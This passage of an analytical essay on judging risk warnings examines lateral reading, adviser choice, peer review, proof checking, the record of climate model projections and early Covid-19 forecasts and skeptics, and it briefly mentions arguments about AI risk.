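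The groups differed most in where they looked. Historians and students tended to stay on a site and read down it, noting the logo, the domain name and the tone. Fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact-checker left the College's site after eight seconds, learned from Wikipedia that the group had split from the Academy over adoption by gay couples, followed the references, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. Historians are trained to ask who wrote a document and why, but most work in archives, where they can't check sources this way.

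This is the most encouraging result for an aide with ten minutes, because the successful strategy was also the fastest. The strategy applies several of Goldman's criteria for choosing between experts. But the study is small, and the fact-checkers correctly judged the College's reputation without having to determine whether its advice on bullying was correct. Source checking is good at exposing an author who is hiding something, but it helps little with a warning whose authors are well known and openly disagree with equally well-known opponents.

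Searching online to check a news article can also make people more likely to believe it when it is false, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. The problem was worst when the search engine returned low-quality pages. This happens easily with a new false claim, because the sites repeating it may be the only ones that have written about it. Fact-checkers are less exposed to this problem because they look up the organisation behind the claim, which others have usually written about for years.

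### Choosing the adviser who agrees

Many readers rely on someone whose judgement they trust. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, a University of Leicester working paper, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) tested how well people choose such a person. They asked 272 British university students eleven multiple-choice economics questions. At least 70 percent of a panel of academic economists had agreed on the correct answer to each. One question was how likely a randomly chosen student would be to win a merit scholarship that goes to 5 percent of applicants. The answer is less than 5 percent, because the students who usually apply are better than average.

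After each question, the students saw the answers of two computerised advisers. In most sessions one adviser, the "Expert", was right 85 percent of the time. The other, the "Charlatan", always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of laypeople, which was correct for six of the eleven questions. The students then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, without knowing which was which. Most of the students earned money for each correct answer.

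In the first experiment, only 15 percent of students chose the Expert over the Charlatan, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Most picked the adviser who agreed with them more often. This was reasonable given what they knew, because someone who is right more often than chance, and knows nothing else about two advisers, should expect the better one to agree with them more. But the students got fewer than half the questions right and tended to make the same mistakes, so the adviser who agreed with them more was usually the Charlatan.

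In the second experiment the researchers explained how the Charlatan chose its answers, and this should have reversed the students' reasoning. The Charlatan could expect to agree with a typical student on 63 percent of questions. A student who was right 47 percent of the time could expect to agree with the Expert on only about 43 percent:

0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.43

The first term covers questions that both answer correctly, and the second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same one of three wrong answers. So the students should have picked the adviser they agreed with less, but only 28 percent chose the Expert.

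The students then went through the questions again, learning the correct answer to each one, and could switch advisers at any time. By the last question, about half were using the Expert. Alysandratos and colleagues calculate that 69 to 75 percent would have been using the Expert if the students had weighed the evidence properly. These novices were slow to benefit from track records, the evidence Goldman favoured, even though they saw a complete record within minutes.

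Judging by plausibility worked fairly well for the 27 psychology findings but very badly for these economics questions, because many of them had answers that most people find surprising. The reliability of a skeptic's sense of what is plausible therefore depends on the subject, and a skeptic can't learn how reliable it is by asking advisers chosen because they agree with him or her.

### Editors and referees

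Editors at leading journals reject most submissions themselves, often after a brief look, and send the rest to outside referees. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals accepted about 6 percent of them, and 808 were eventually published somewhere. Papers that editors had rejected without review received fewer citations on average than papers rejected after review, so the editors' quick judgements predicted later citations to some extent.

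The best-known result is that the three journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review. A journal that accepts very few papers will miss most of the best ones unless its editors' judgement is excellent. If the journals had picked the same number of these 808 papers by lottery, they would have had about a one in three chance of missing all 14. The result is therefore good evidence that the editors couldn't reliably recognise future successes, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them.

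Citations are also a poor measure of truth. Scientists cite papers to attack them as well as to build on them. *The Lancet*'s 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, retracted in 2010, has more than a thousand citations, most of them critical. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that papers in leading journals whose results failed to replicate had more citations than those whose results held up. Some of the 14 rejected papers may have been important and correct, and others may only have been exciting. Their authors may also have improved them after rejection.

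Two experiments at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, cast doubt on whether a full reading would have done better than the editors' quick judgement. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from the referees nor asking referees to sign their reports made a difference.

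In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 referees a series of papers with nine major errors planted in each. The referees found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training helped only slightly. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, an error that can ruin a clinical trial. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

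Suppose each referee has a 29 percent chance of noticing a given major error, as in the first of Schroter's papers, and referees make their mistakes independently. Three referees would then catch the error 64 percent of the time, and it would take seven to pass 90 percent. In practice some errors are harder for everyone to see, so adding referees helps less than this. A careful reading by one specialist is worth more than a glance, but it falls well short of the infallible check assumed in simple models of triage. A hundred-page risk argument may still contain a serious flaw after three experts have read it and found none.

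Some institutions nevertheless use peer review as a screening rule, because they have no better practical option. arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators who check that submissions are appropriate but don't referee them. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting new results) only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. The moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references, and AI had made such papers quick to write.

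This rule is pure triage, since a moderator can apply it without assessing the argument. It particularly affects arguments about AI risk. A researcher who has run an experiment on deceptive behaviour in a language model can still post the result immediately, but one who has written a forty-page argument that such behaviour could end in disaster must first get it through peer review, which may take months, or publish it elsewhere. arXiv said that it had never formally accepted position papers and had only let good ones in at the moderators' discretion. Moderators no longer have to decide which ones are good, but the journal and conference referees who now make that decision are no better at finding errors than they were before.

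### Ten signs of a wrong proof

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have long received far more claimed solutions to famous problems from strangers than they could check. In 2008 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* on his blog. Some of the signs concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting program for mathematics), spending pages on textbook material, or dwelling on the philosophical importance of the result. Aaronson joked that the TeX test alone catches at least 60 percent of wrong breakthroughs, and named two distinguished physicists, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, as exceptions.

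Other signs of error require some knowledge of the field but not a full reading. The method might seem to prove something much stronger than the claim, perhaps something false. It might conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or the techniques might look too weak for the problem. A specialist can often check for these signs in an hour, and they are harder to hide than poor typesetting.

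In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to settle whether P equals NP. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and a correct answer carries a $1 million prize. Deolalikar knew the field and had typeset the manuscript properly, so the cruder warning signs didn't apply. Aaronson hadn't worked through the proof, but he offered to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if it was right. Within about two weeks specialists had found serious gaps. One objection was that the method appeared to show that certain problems known to be easy are hard, which is the sign about proving too much.

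A reader can ask the same question of an argument about risk. If the reasoning that predicts catastrophe from one technology would have predicted it equally from several earlier ones that turned out to be safe, it probably contains a mistake. Aaronson's other signs apply less well to arguments about risk. They come from long experience in a field where wrong claims are eventually decisively refuted, so an expert can learn what wrong claims tend to look like. Few people who judge warnings of catastrophe have had such practice.

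### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians increasingly have an alternative to such rules. An author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit, and run it through a proof checker. A small central program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. It checks the last of a hundred thousand lines as strictly as the first.

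Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows what formal proof checking can add to refereeing. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but couldn't check all of it. Hales and collaborators then wrote a formal version, and in 2014 they announced that proof checkers had accepted all of it.

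Once a proof-checking program has accepted a proof, readers can ignore the author's credentials, the argument's length, the typesetting and whether an AI wrote it. They still need to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, because a valid proof may be of a different theorem from the one in the title. That statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. A busy mathematician who receives a claimed breakthrough from a stranger can now ask for a formal version before reading any of it.

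An office that receives a warning can't make the same request, because a checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI multiplies six probabilities to reach about 5 percent. A program could confirm that the multiplication is right and that the six premises together imply the conclusion, but it could not assess the 40 percent that Carlsmith gave to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. If that figure were 4 percent, the total would fall to about 0.5 percent and the argument would still pass the check.

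Formal methods could still help a little. Formalising an argument forces its author to state assumptions that ordinary prose can hide, and to use a word such as "power" in the same sense throughout. Parts of some risk arguments, such as a theorem about how an idealised agent behaves, are mathematics, and a program can check them completely. But a skeptic could accept every step of a verified argument and still doubt its premises, such as the 40 percent figure. Most of the disagreement between skeptics and believers is about premises, and the only way to check those is to gather evidence about the world.

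## Climate warnings and their doubters

Scientists have been making numerical forecasts of global warming since about 1970, and enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened. That makes climate change one of the few long technical risk arguments whose premises anyone can now partly check. In outline, the argument has six steps:

1. Carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space.
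2. People are adding these gases to the air, mainly by burning fossil fuels.
3. The added gas warms the surface, and side effects such as extra water vapour increase the warming.
4. Emissions will continue for long enough to make the warming large.
5. Warming on that scale will do serious harm, through heat, drought and rising seas.
6. Cutting emissions will cost less than the harm it prevents.

The first four steps can be tested against temperature records. The fifth needs separate evidence about crops, coasts and health, and the sixth also depends on how much people value the welfare of later generations. So a reader could accept every forecast of warming and still reasonably oppose a particular remedy.

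### Scoring the forecasts

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen came from 11 scientific papers, and three from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Ten of the 17 matched the measured warming within the margin of error, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

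The best-known inaccurate warming projection is one that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 and that featured in testimony to the US Senate. Of his three emissions scenarios, Hansen called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, and critics still cite the projection as proof that climate models exaggerate.

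A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emit more or less than its author assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, which measures how far greenhouse gases and other influences have upset the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. They divided each projection's warming (ΔT) by its increase in forcing (ΔF), and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

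implied warming at doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. Suppose a model predicts 0.3°C of warming per decade as forcing rises by 0.6 watts, but the world warms by 0.2°C as forcing rises by 0.4. The forecast is 50 percent too high. Yet multiplying 3.7 by the ratio of warming to forcing gives 1.85°C per doubling for both the model and the world, so the error came from the model's emissions assumptions rather than its physics.

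On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, including Hansen's Scenario B. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 percent faster than it did in reality. After adjusting for this, the model's warming is still about a fifth too high, which is within the margin of error. Much of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of gases that includes CFCs. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs because they damage the ozone layer, and those cuts helped make Hansen's warming projection look exaggerated.

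Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection two skill scores. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the projection did no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill at predicting temperature | Skill at predicting warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
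| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell's forecast was excellent, but his model produced too much warming for a given forcing, probably because it left out the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat. He also omitted every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Hansen's Scenario A was a poor forecast from a much better model. Someone who judged the two arguments only by their predicted temperatures would have trusted the one with the worse model.

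The adjustment is generous to the modellers in one respect, because a senator in 1988 needed to know how much the world would warm, and the fourth step, about future emissions, was part of the case. Hansen's critics were right that his central forecast was too high. Scientists also have to estimate the forcing that actually occurred, and the more uncertain that estimate is, the more easily a model passes. The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, since three are runs of a single model. But the early successes are hard to dismiss as extrapolation, because scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. In a summary on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, the team concluded that models were getting things right "for mostly the right reasons".

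*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) later applied similar methods to projections that the oil company's own scientists, who had the opposite financial interest, reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent proved accurate, depending on the test, and the average projected warming was 0.2°C per decade, about the same as in academic and government projections. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science. Its internal forecasts would have been telling evidence for an outsider who distrusted academic scientists because they depended on climate grants, but outsiders could not see them at the time.

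### Errors in both directions

Doubters could point to real failures. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper, the least accurate in the table, underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide and warned that dust and smoke might cool the planet enough to start an ice age. Schneider, later famous for his remarks on honesty and effectiveness, soon revised the estimate. In 2009 Al Gore told a conference in Copenhagen that there was a 75 percent chance the Arctic Ocean would lose all its ice for part of the summer within five to seven years. In September 2016 it still had more than 4 million square kilometres of ice. The scientist Gore cited said he didn't know where the figure came from. The IPCC wrote in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and withdrew the claim in 2010 because it had no sound evidence for it.

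Skeptics who checked the details sometimes found mistakes. In 2007 Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in mineral exploration, noticed that NASA had joined two sets of American temperature data incorrectly. NASA's correction lowered the US averages from 2000 onwards by about 0.15°C but barely changed the global figures. A year earlier, a panel of the US National Research Council had agreed with McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick that one statistical step in a famous thousand-year temperature reconstruction could distort its shape. The panel also found that the step had little effect on the overall result.

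The physicist Richard Muller suspected that badly placed weather stations had inflated the warming trend. His group, funded in part by a foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch, built a new temperature record called Berkeley Earth, using many more stations than earlier records had. The new record closely matched the earlier ones, and in 2012 Muller announced that he had changed his mind. Hausfather and colleagues used Berkeley Earth as one of their five sources of observed temperatures.

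One technical objection still has force. John Christy, who helps run a satellite temperature record and has long criticised climate models, argued that they overestimate how fast the air high above the tropics warms. The IPCC accepted in its 2021 report that most models do. RealClimate's *Climate model projections compared to observations* now tracks satellite measurements of the air at altitude as well as surface temperatures. A model can therefore predict surface warming well and still get part of the atmosphere wrong.

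Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate Change Prediction* that scientists more often err toward caution than alarm. They call this "erring on the side of least drama", and suggest that professional norms such as restraint and dispassion lead scientists to distrust alarming results more than reassuring ones. Sea-level measurements support their argument. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that sea level had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with 2 millimetres in the IPCC's central projection. Brysse and colleagues chose which cases to examine, though, and acknowledge some overpredictions. For surface temperature, Hausfather and colleagues found no consistent error in either direction. A reader who routinely adjusted warming forecasts down for alarmism or up for excessive caution would have made them less accurate.

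### What doubters relied on

Few members of the public can check the data as McIntyre and Muller did. For most people, the strongest cue is political. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* compares politicians with citizens in eight countries and finds a wider ideological split over human-caused warming among the politicians. Education, age and gender made little difference. This is a problem for any system that relies on legislators to screen warnings for everyone else.

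Dislike of the proposed remedy is another cue. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) suggests that many people doubt a problem because they object to the proposed solution. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Americans read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55 percent when the policy relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

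The effect extends beyond conservatives. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. These experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so each percentage comes from a fairly small group and the true effect may be smaller than 33 points. But the design isolates the mistake well, because the cost of a carbon tax matters to the sixth step of the argument but has no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

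Local weather also has a slight effect on belief. Egan and Mullin (2012), in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes*, combined American surveys with weather records. For every three degrees Fahrenheit by which the past week had been warmer than normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe brought a snowball into the Senate as evidence against global warming. That year was the warmest on record up to then. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so a cold week in Washington is very weak evidence about global temperature.

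It is less clear whether frightening language makes people dismiss the warning. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2011 that, among people who strongly believed the world is just, dire messages increased skepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they offered one. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists disagree about whether such effects exist and whom they affect. The evidence that fear helps is no stronger. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a threatening message had made young adults more worried and more willing to take part in activism, but they did not find those effects again.

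### Does scientific knowledge help?

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that American adults who knew more science were very slightly less concerned about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), and so were those who were better with numbers (−0.09). The 1,540 participants answered questions about basic science and arithmetic, and rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. If doubters simply lacked the knowledge to follow the argument, people who knew more science should have been more concerned.

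Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from interference gave an average rating of 3.15, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility gave 7.4. As science and number skills rose, concern fell in the first group (−0.12) and rose in the second (0.08), so the gap was widest among the people with the strongest skills. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

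One explanation for why people adopt their group's view of climate change is that doing so is sensible for each of them. One person's opinion doesn't noticeably affect the climate, but it can affect how colleagues treat that person. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about warming might lose friends, as might an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who reason well may be better at finding arguments for the view their group expects.

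The correlations are small, however. Skill accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern in the first group and 0.6 percent in the second. The study also measured people only once, so it cannot show that learning science makes people's views diverge.

Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans about 17 disputed scientific topics. They measured how analytically and open-mindedly people think, which is related to scientific knowledge but distinct from it. In the first sample, better thinkers were more likely to accept global warming among Democrats (a correlation of 0.30), with no clear difference among Republicans (−0.04). In the second, better thinkers were more likely to accept it among Democrats (0.40) and less likely among Republicans (−0.16). Only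 global warming, evolution and the big bang showed this split in either sample. Of 68 correlations calculated separately by party, 40 linked better thinking with the scientific position and six linked it with the opposite.

*Reasoning about climate change* examines what causes the pattern where it does appear. In a pilot study for the paper, better thinkers again disagreed more along party lines when judging arguments about climate, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's prior beliefs. Better thinkers were comparing each argument more closely with what they already believed, as Bayes' rule requires, rather than favouring their party. If those beliefs came from a partisan source, though, careful reasoning would preserve any errors in them.

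*Politicized climate science* reports a national experiment that reproduced Kahan's correlation but found little sign that scientific knowledge made people's reasoning more biased or their views more divided when they received new information. On present evidence, a skeptic's intelligence or scientific education is a very poor guide to whether that person was right to dismiss climate warnings, and there is no good reason to think that teaching people science makes them more biased or polarized.

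### Telling people that scientists agree

Outsiders can also rely on agreement among experts, one of the signs on Anderson's checklist. Between 97 and 99.9 percent of peer-reviewed climate research agrees that human activity is changing the climate, but many people think experts are more divided. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed that correcting this mistake leads people to accept climate change and then to support action, and backed the idea with an experiment on 1,104 Americans.

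*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) was much larger, with 10,527 participants. Before seeing any message, they thought on average that 85 percent of climate scientists agreed. Some then read that 97 percent do. The table gives the effects and the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the message would score higher than one who did not. A message with no effect would give 50 percent.

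| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People clearly learned from the message what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed only slightly. The effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding that 88 percent of climate scientists consider the situation a crisis made no further difference. Most participants came through social media, and 68 percent had degrees, so many may already have accepted climate change, leaving the message little room to change their beliefs.

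Some researchers had feared that such messages would antagonise conservatives, and Rode (2022) describes a continuing dispute over whether they do. In the 27 countries, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. That result does not show whether these groups trusted the scientists any more afterwards. Orchinik, Gershman and colleagues propose that readers also infer something about climate scientists from a consensus message. A reader who already suspects the scientists of following one another might take near-unanimity as a sign of conformity, which is Goldman's point about followers.

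Newer results are similar. The Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides* describes an American tournament that compared well-known messages. The consensus message did most to increase belief that the world has warmed, but only by a few percentage points, and no message made people more willing to donate to environmental groups. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports a change in belief after short doorstep conversations, but its sample of 158 people is too small to measure the effect precisely. Telling people how many of their fellow citizens support climate policies works no better. In the experiment described in the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change*, people remembered what they had learned but hardly changed their own support.

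Averages could hide large differences between countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But the study covered 63 countries, and with that many comparisons a few results will look striking by chance. Većkalov and colleagues found evidence that the effect of consensus messages on support for action does not differ between countries.

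### Did the dismissals track the evidence?

In the early 1970s, a specialist had reasonable grounds for doubting that dangerous warming was coming. The models were crude and disagreed about the effect of carbon dioxide, and recent temperatures seemed to be falling. Those grounds weakened as the models improved and the world warmed, and doubters who followed the evidence, as Muller did, could see this. Many members of the public relied on cues that had no connection to whether the physics was right. For example, opponents of a carbon tax would dislike it just as much if carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature. Such cues can't test the first three steps of the argument, and people who rejected those steps because of them rejected a sound argument. However, most of the evidence about these cues comes from surveys after 2010, when the parties had already taken sides. The first doubters may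 have had other reasons.

Climate is also a case that people discuss because the warming arrived. Of the 20 sound arguments that reached the three imaginary aides, Anna, the good judge, dismissed five, and Ben, who chose no better than chance, dismissed 18. If a person who was equally likely to be an Anna or a Ben dismissed a sound climate argument, the chance that they are a Ben rises to 78 percent. The dismissal is therefore evidence against the skeptic's judgment, but not decisive evidence. Heeding the warning is even weaker evidence of good judgment, because Clara, who read most arguments whatever their quality, was slightly more likely than Anna to read a sound one.

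## Pandemic warnings and false alarms

People who judged warnings about a new coronavirus in early 2020 learned within weeks whether they were right, which may take decades with climate warnings. Several of them had put dates and numbers on what they expected, so their claims can be compared with both the evidence they had at the time and what happened.

### A warning on one page

On 26 January 2020, three days after China sealed off Wuhan, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, a one-page argument that governments should restrict travel at once. They argue that outbreaks are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few extreme ones do most of the harm, so the average past outbreak is a poor guide to the next. Air travel makes the extremes worse. They also argue that when a hazard could ruin a whole society, governments must not weigh costs against benefits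 in the usual way, because ruin becomes nearly certain if people take even a small risk of it often enough. If each outbreak had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 outbreaks and a less than 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

Much of this held up. The virus spread worldwide, people without symptoms passed it on, and contact tracing collapsed in many countries because there were too many cases. But the three authors expected early death rates to be too low, because deaths lag behind cases, and the early rates turned out to be too high. In early March the World Health Organization (WHO) put deaths at 3.4 percent of reported cases. October estimates that included undetected infections implied that about 0.5 percent of infected people worldwide died.

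A skeptic in January could also have asked Aaronson's question about whether the argument proves too much. Very little in it depends on this particular virus, and it would have supported the same response to SARS in 2003 or Ebola in 2014. That may not be a flaw, since early travel limits may be worth imposing on ten outbreaks to stop one if they do little harm. But someone would have to estimate that harm, and Norman and colleagues rule out that calculation.

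### A 3 percent chance

On 20 February 2020, a panel of superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments, gave a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases a month later. Scott Alexander made this forecast famous in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). *New blog*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how people communicate risk, reports the same figure and adds that two weeks later the panel saw no reason to change it.

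The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January, when the WHO had reported 2,798 cases. It asked what the WHO's count would be on 20 March and offered five ranges, the highest being "more than 200,000". Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) published the panel's later view of the same question.

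| Date | Cases the WHO had reported | Superforecasters' chance of more than 200,000 by 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | about 75,700 | 3% |
| Early March | about 95,000 | 4% at most |
| 12–13 March | 125,288 | 13% |
| 19 March | about 209,800 | (already passed) |

On 20 February all but about a thousand of the reported cases were in China, where new cases were falling. For the total to pass 200,000 in time, the count elsewhere had to grow more than a hundredfold, doubling about every four days, which an uncontrolled respiratory virus can do. The panel was in effect betting that other countries would contain the virus or would fail to test for it.

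Some specialists were much more worried. In mid-February, a Harvard epidemiologist told the *Wall Street Journal* that a global pandemic was likely, according to Daily Kos' *There are officially 67 000 cases of COVID 19*. Others were thinking of SARS, which infected about 8,000 people and then disappeared. KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* describes how that memory influenced American scientists' reactions. *A failure of prediction?*, a reply to Alexander, objects that one success against SARS should not have reassured anyone, since people have failed to control almost every other respiratory virus that spreads between humans. The two groups had different base rates in mind, and the more pessimistic one came from a much larger set of viruses.

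By 13 March the panel had less excuse for a low forecast. Daily new cases had just risen from 5,000 to 7,000. Eurasia Group calculated that the total would reach about 190,000 at the current rate, and warned that the rate could easily rise. If daily cases grew by only 10 percent a day from 7,000, the total would reach about 213,000 by 20 March. The panel still gave an 86 percent probability to a total between 100,000 and 200,000.

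One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because events with a true 3 percent chance happen about one time in 33. The result also depended on where the question's top range started. If it had started at 250,000, the forecast would not be cited as a failure. In June 2020, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) praised the same team for predicting in early February that the count would be between 100,000 and 200,000, while noting that it reached 200,000 a day early.

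### Treating "not proven" as "no"

Alexander blames journalists and officials who waited for proof, not the forecasters. His examples include a Vox tweet that answered "No" to the question of whether this would be a deadly pandemic, and a *Daily Beast* article that called flu the real threat. He reasons that the pandemic must have been hard to predict if investors and superforecasters both missed it, and the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. But he doubts that anyone could have justified putting the probability of a pandemic below 10 percent once Wuhan was locked down, and he thinks a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe was enough to make it a major story.

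Alexander contrasts them with Kelsey Piper, also of Vox, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and later urged readers to stock up on essentials. Her advice was right even though she had misjudged the likelihood. Alexander had seen a similar gap between belief and action in a survey he ran. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave the procedure a 12 percent chance of working. People with no interest in it gave it 15 percent. The two groups held nearly the same beliefs but had different thresholds for acting on them.

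The 10 percent figure is Alexander's own guess, and he made it in April. He is also too generous to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, another person who warned early. She called for preparation in February 2020, but in 2014 she had warned about Ebola in similar terms, quoting an official projection of up to a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander says this was not a failed prediction, because she was only saying that the epidemic might be disastrous. That is fair to Tufekci, but readers can't build a track record out of warnings that no outcome could prove wrong, so they can't distinguish her from someone who is alarmed by everything.

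In January, it was reasonable to doubt that the outbreak would become a global disaster, since nobody knew how easily the virus spread and SARS was its closest relative. That doubt was no longer reasonable by the last week of February, because South Korea, Iran and Italy all had large outbreaks. Some arguments were bad from the start because they ignored how fast the numbers could grow. People pointed out that the United States had only ten known cases, but ten cases that double every four days become more than a thousand in four weeks. Comparing the virus's deaths so far with those from flu ignored growth in the same way.

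### Too little data to act on

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his work on unreliable medical research, published the best-known skeptical argument on 17 March. In *A fiasco in the making* (2020), he wrote that the pandemic might be "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". No country had tested a random sample of its people, so nobody knew how many had caught the virus or what share of them died. Meanwhile, governments were starting lockdowns that might last months, with unknown consequences.

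According to Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, a sympathetic account that the magazine later had to correct on several points, he said American deaths could be as low as 10,000 or could approach the levels of the 1918 flu, and critics seized on the low figure. He had reached it by supposing that 1 percent of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3 percent of those would die:

330 million × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 10,000

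The assumed death rate was low but not absurd, given the later worldwide estimate of about 0.5 percent. The larger error was assuming that only 1 percent of people would catch a new virus to which almost nobody was immune, and a reader with time to check one step should have checked that assumption. With 20 percent infected, the same death rate gives about 200,000 deaths instead of 10,000. The actual toll passed 10,000 within three weeks and reached about 380,000 by the end of the year.

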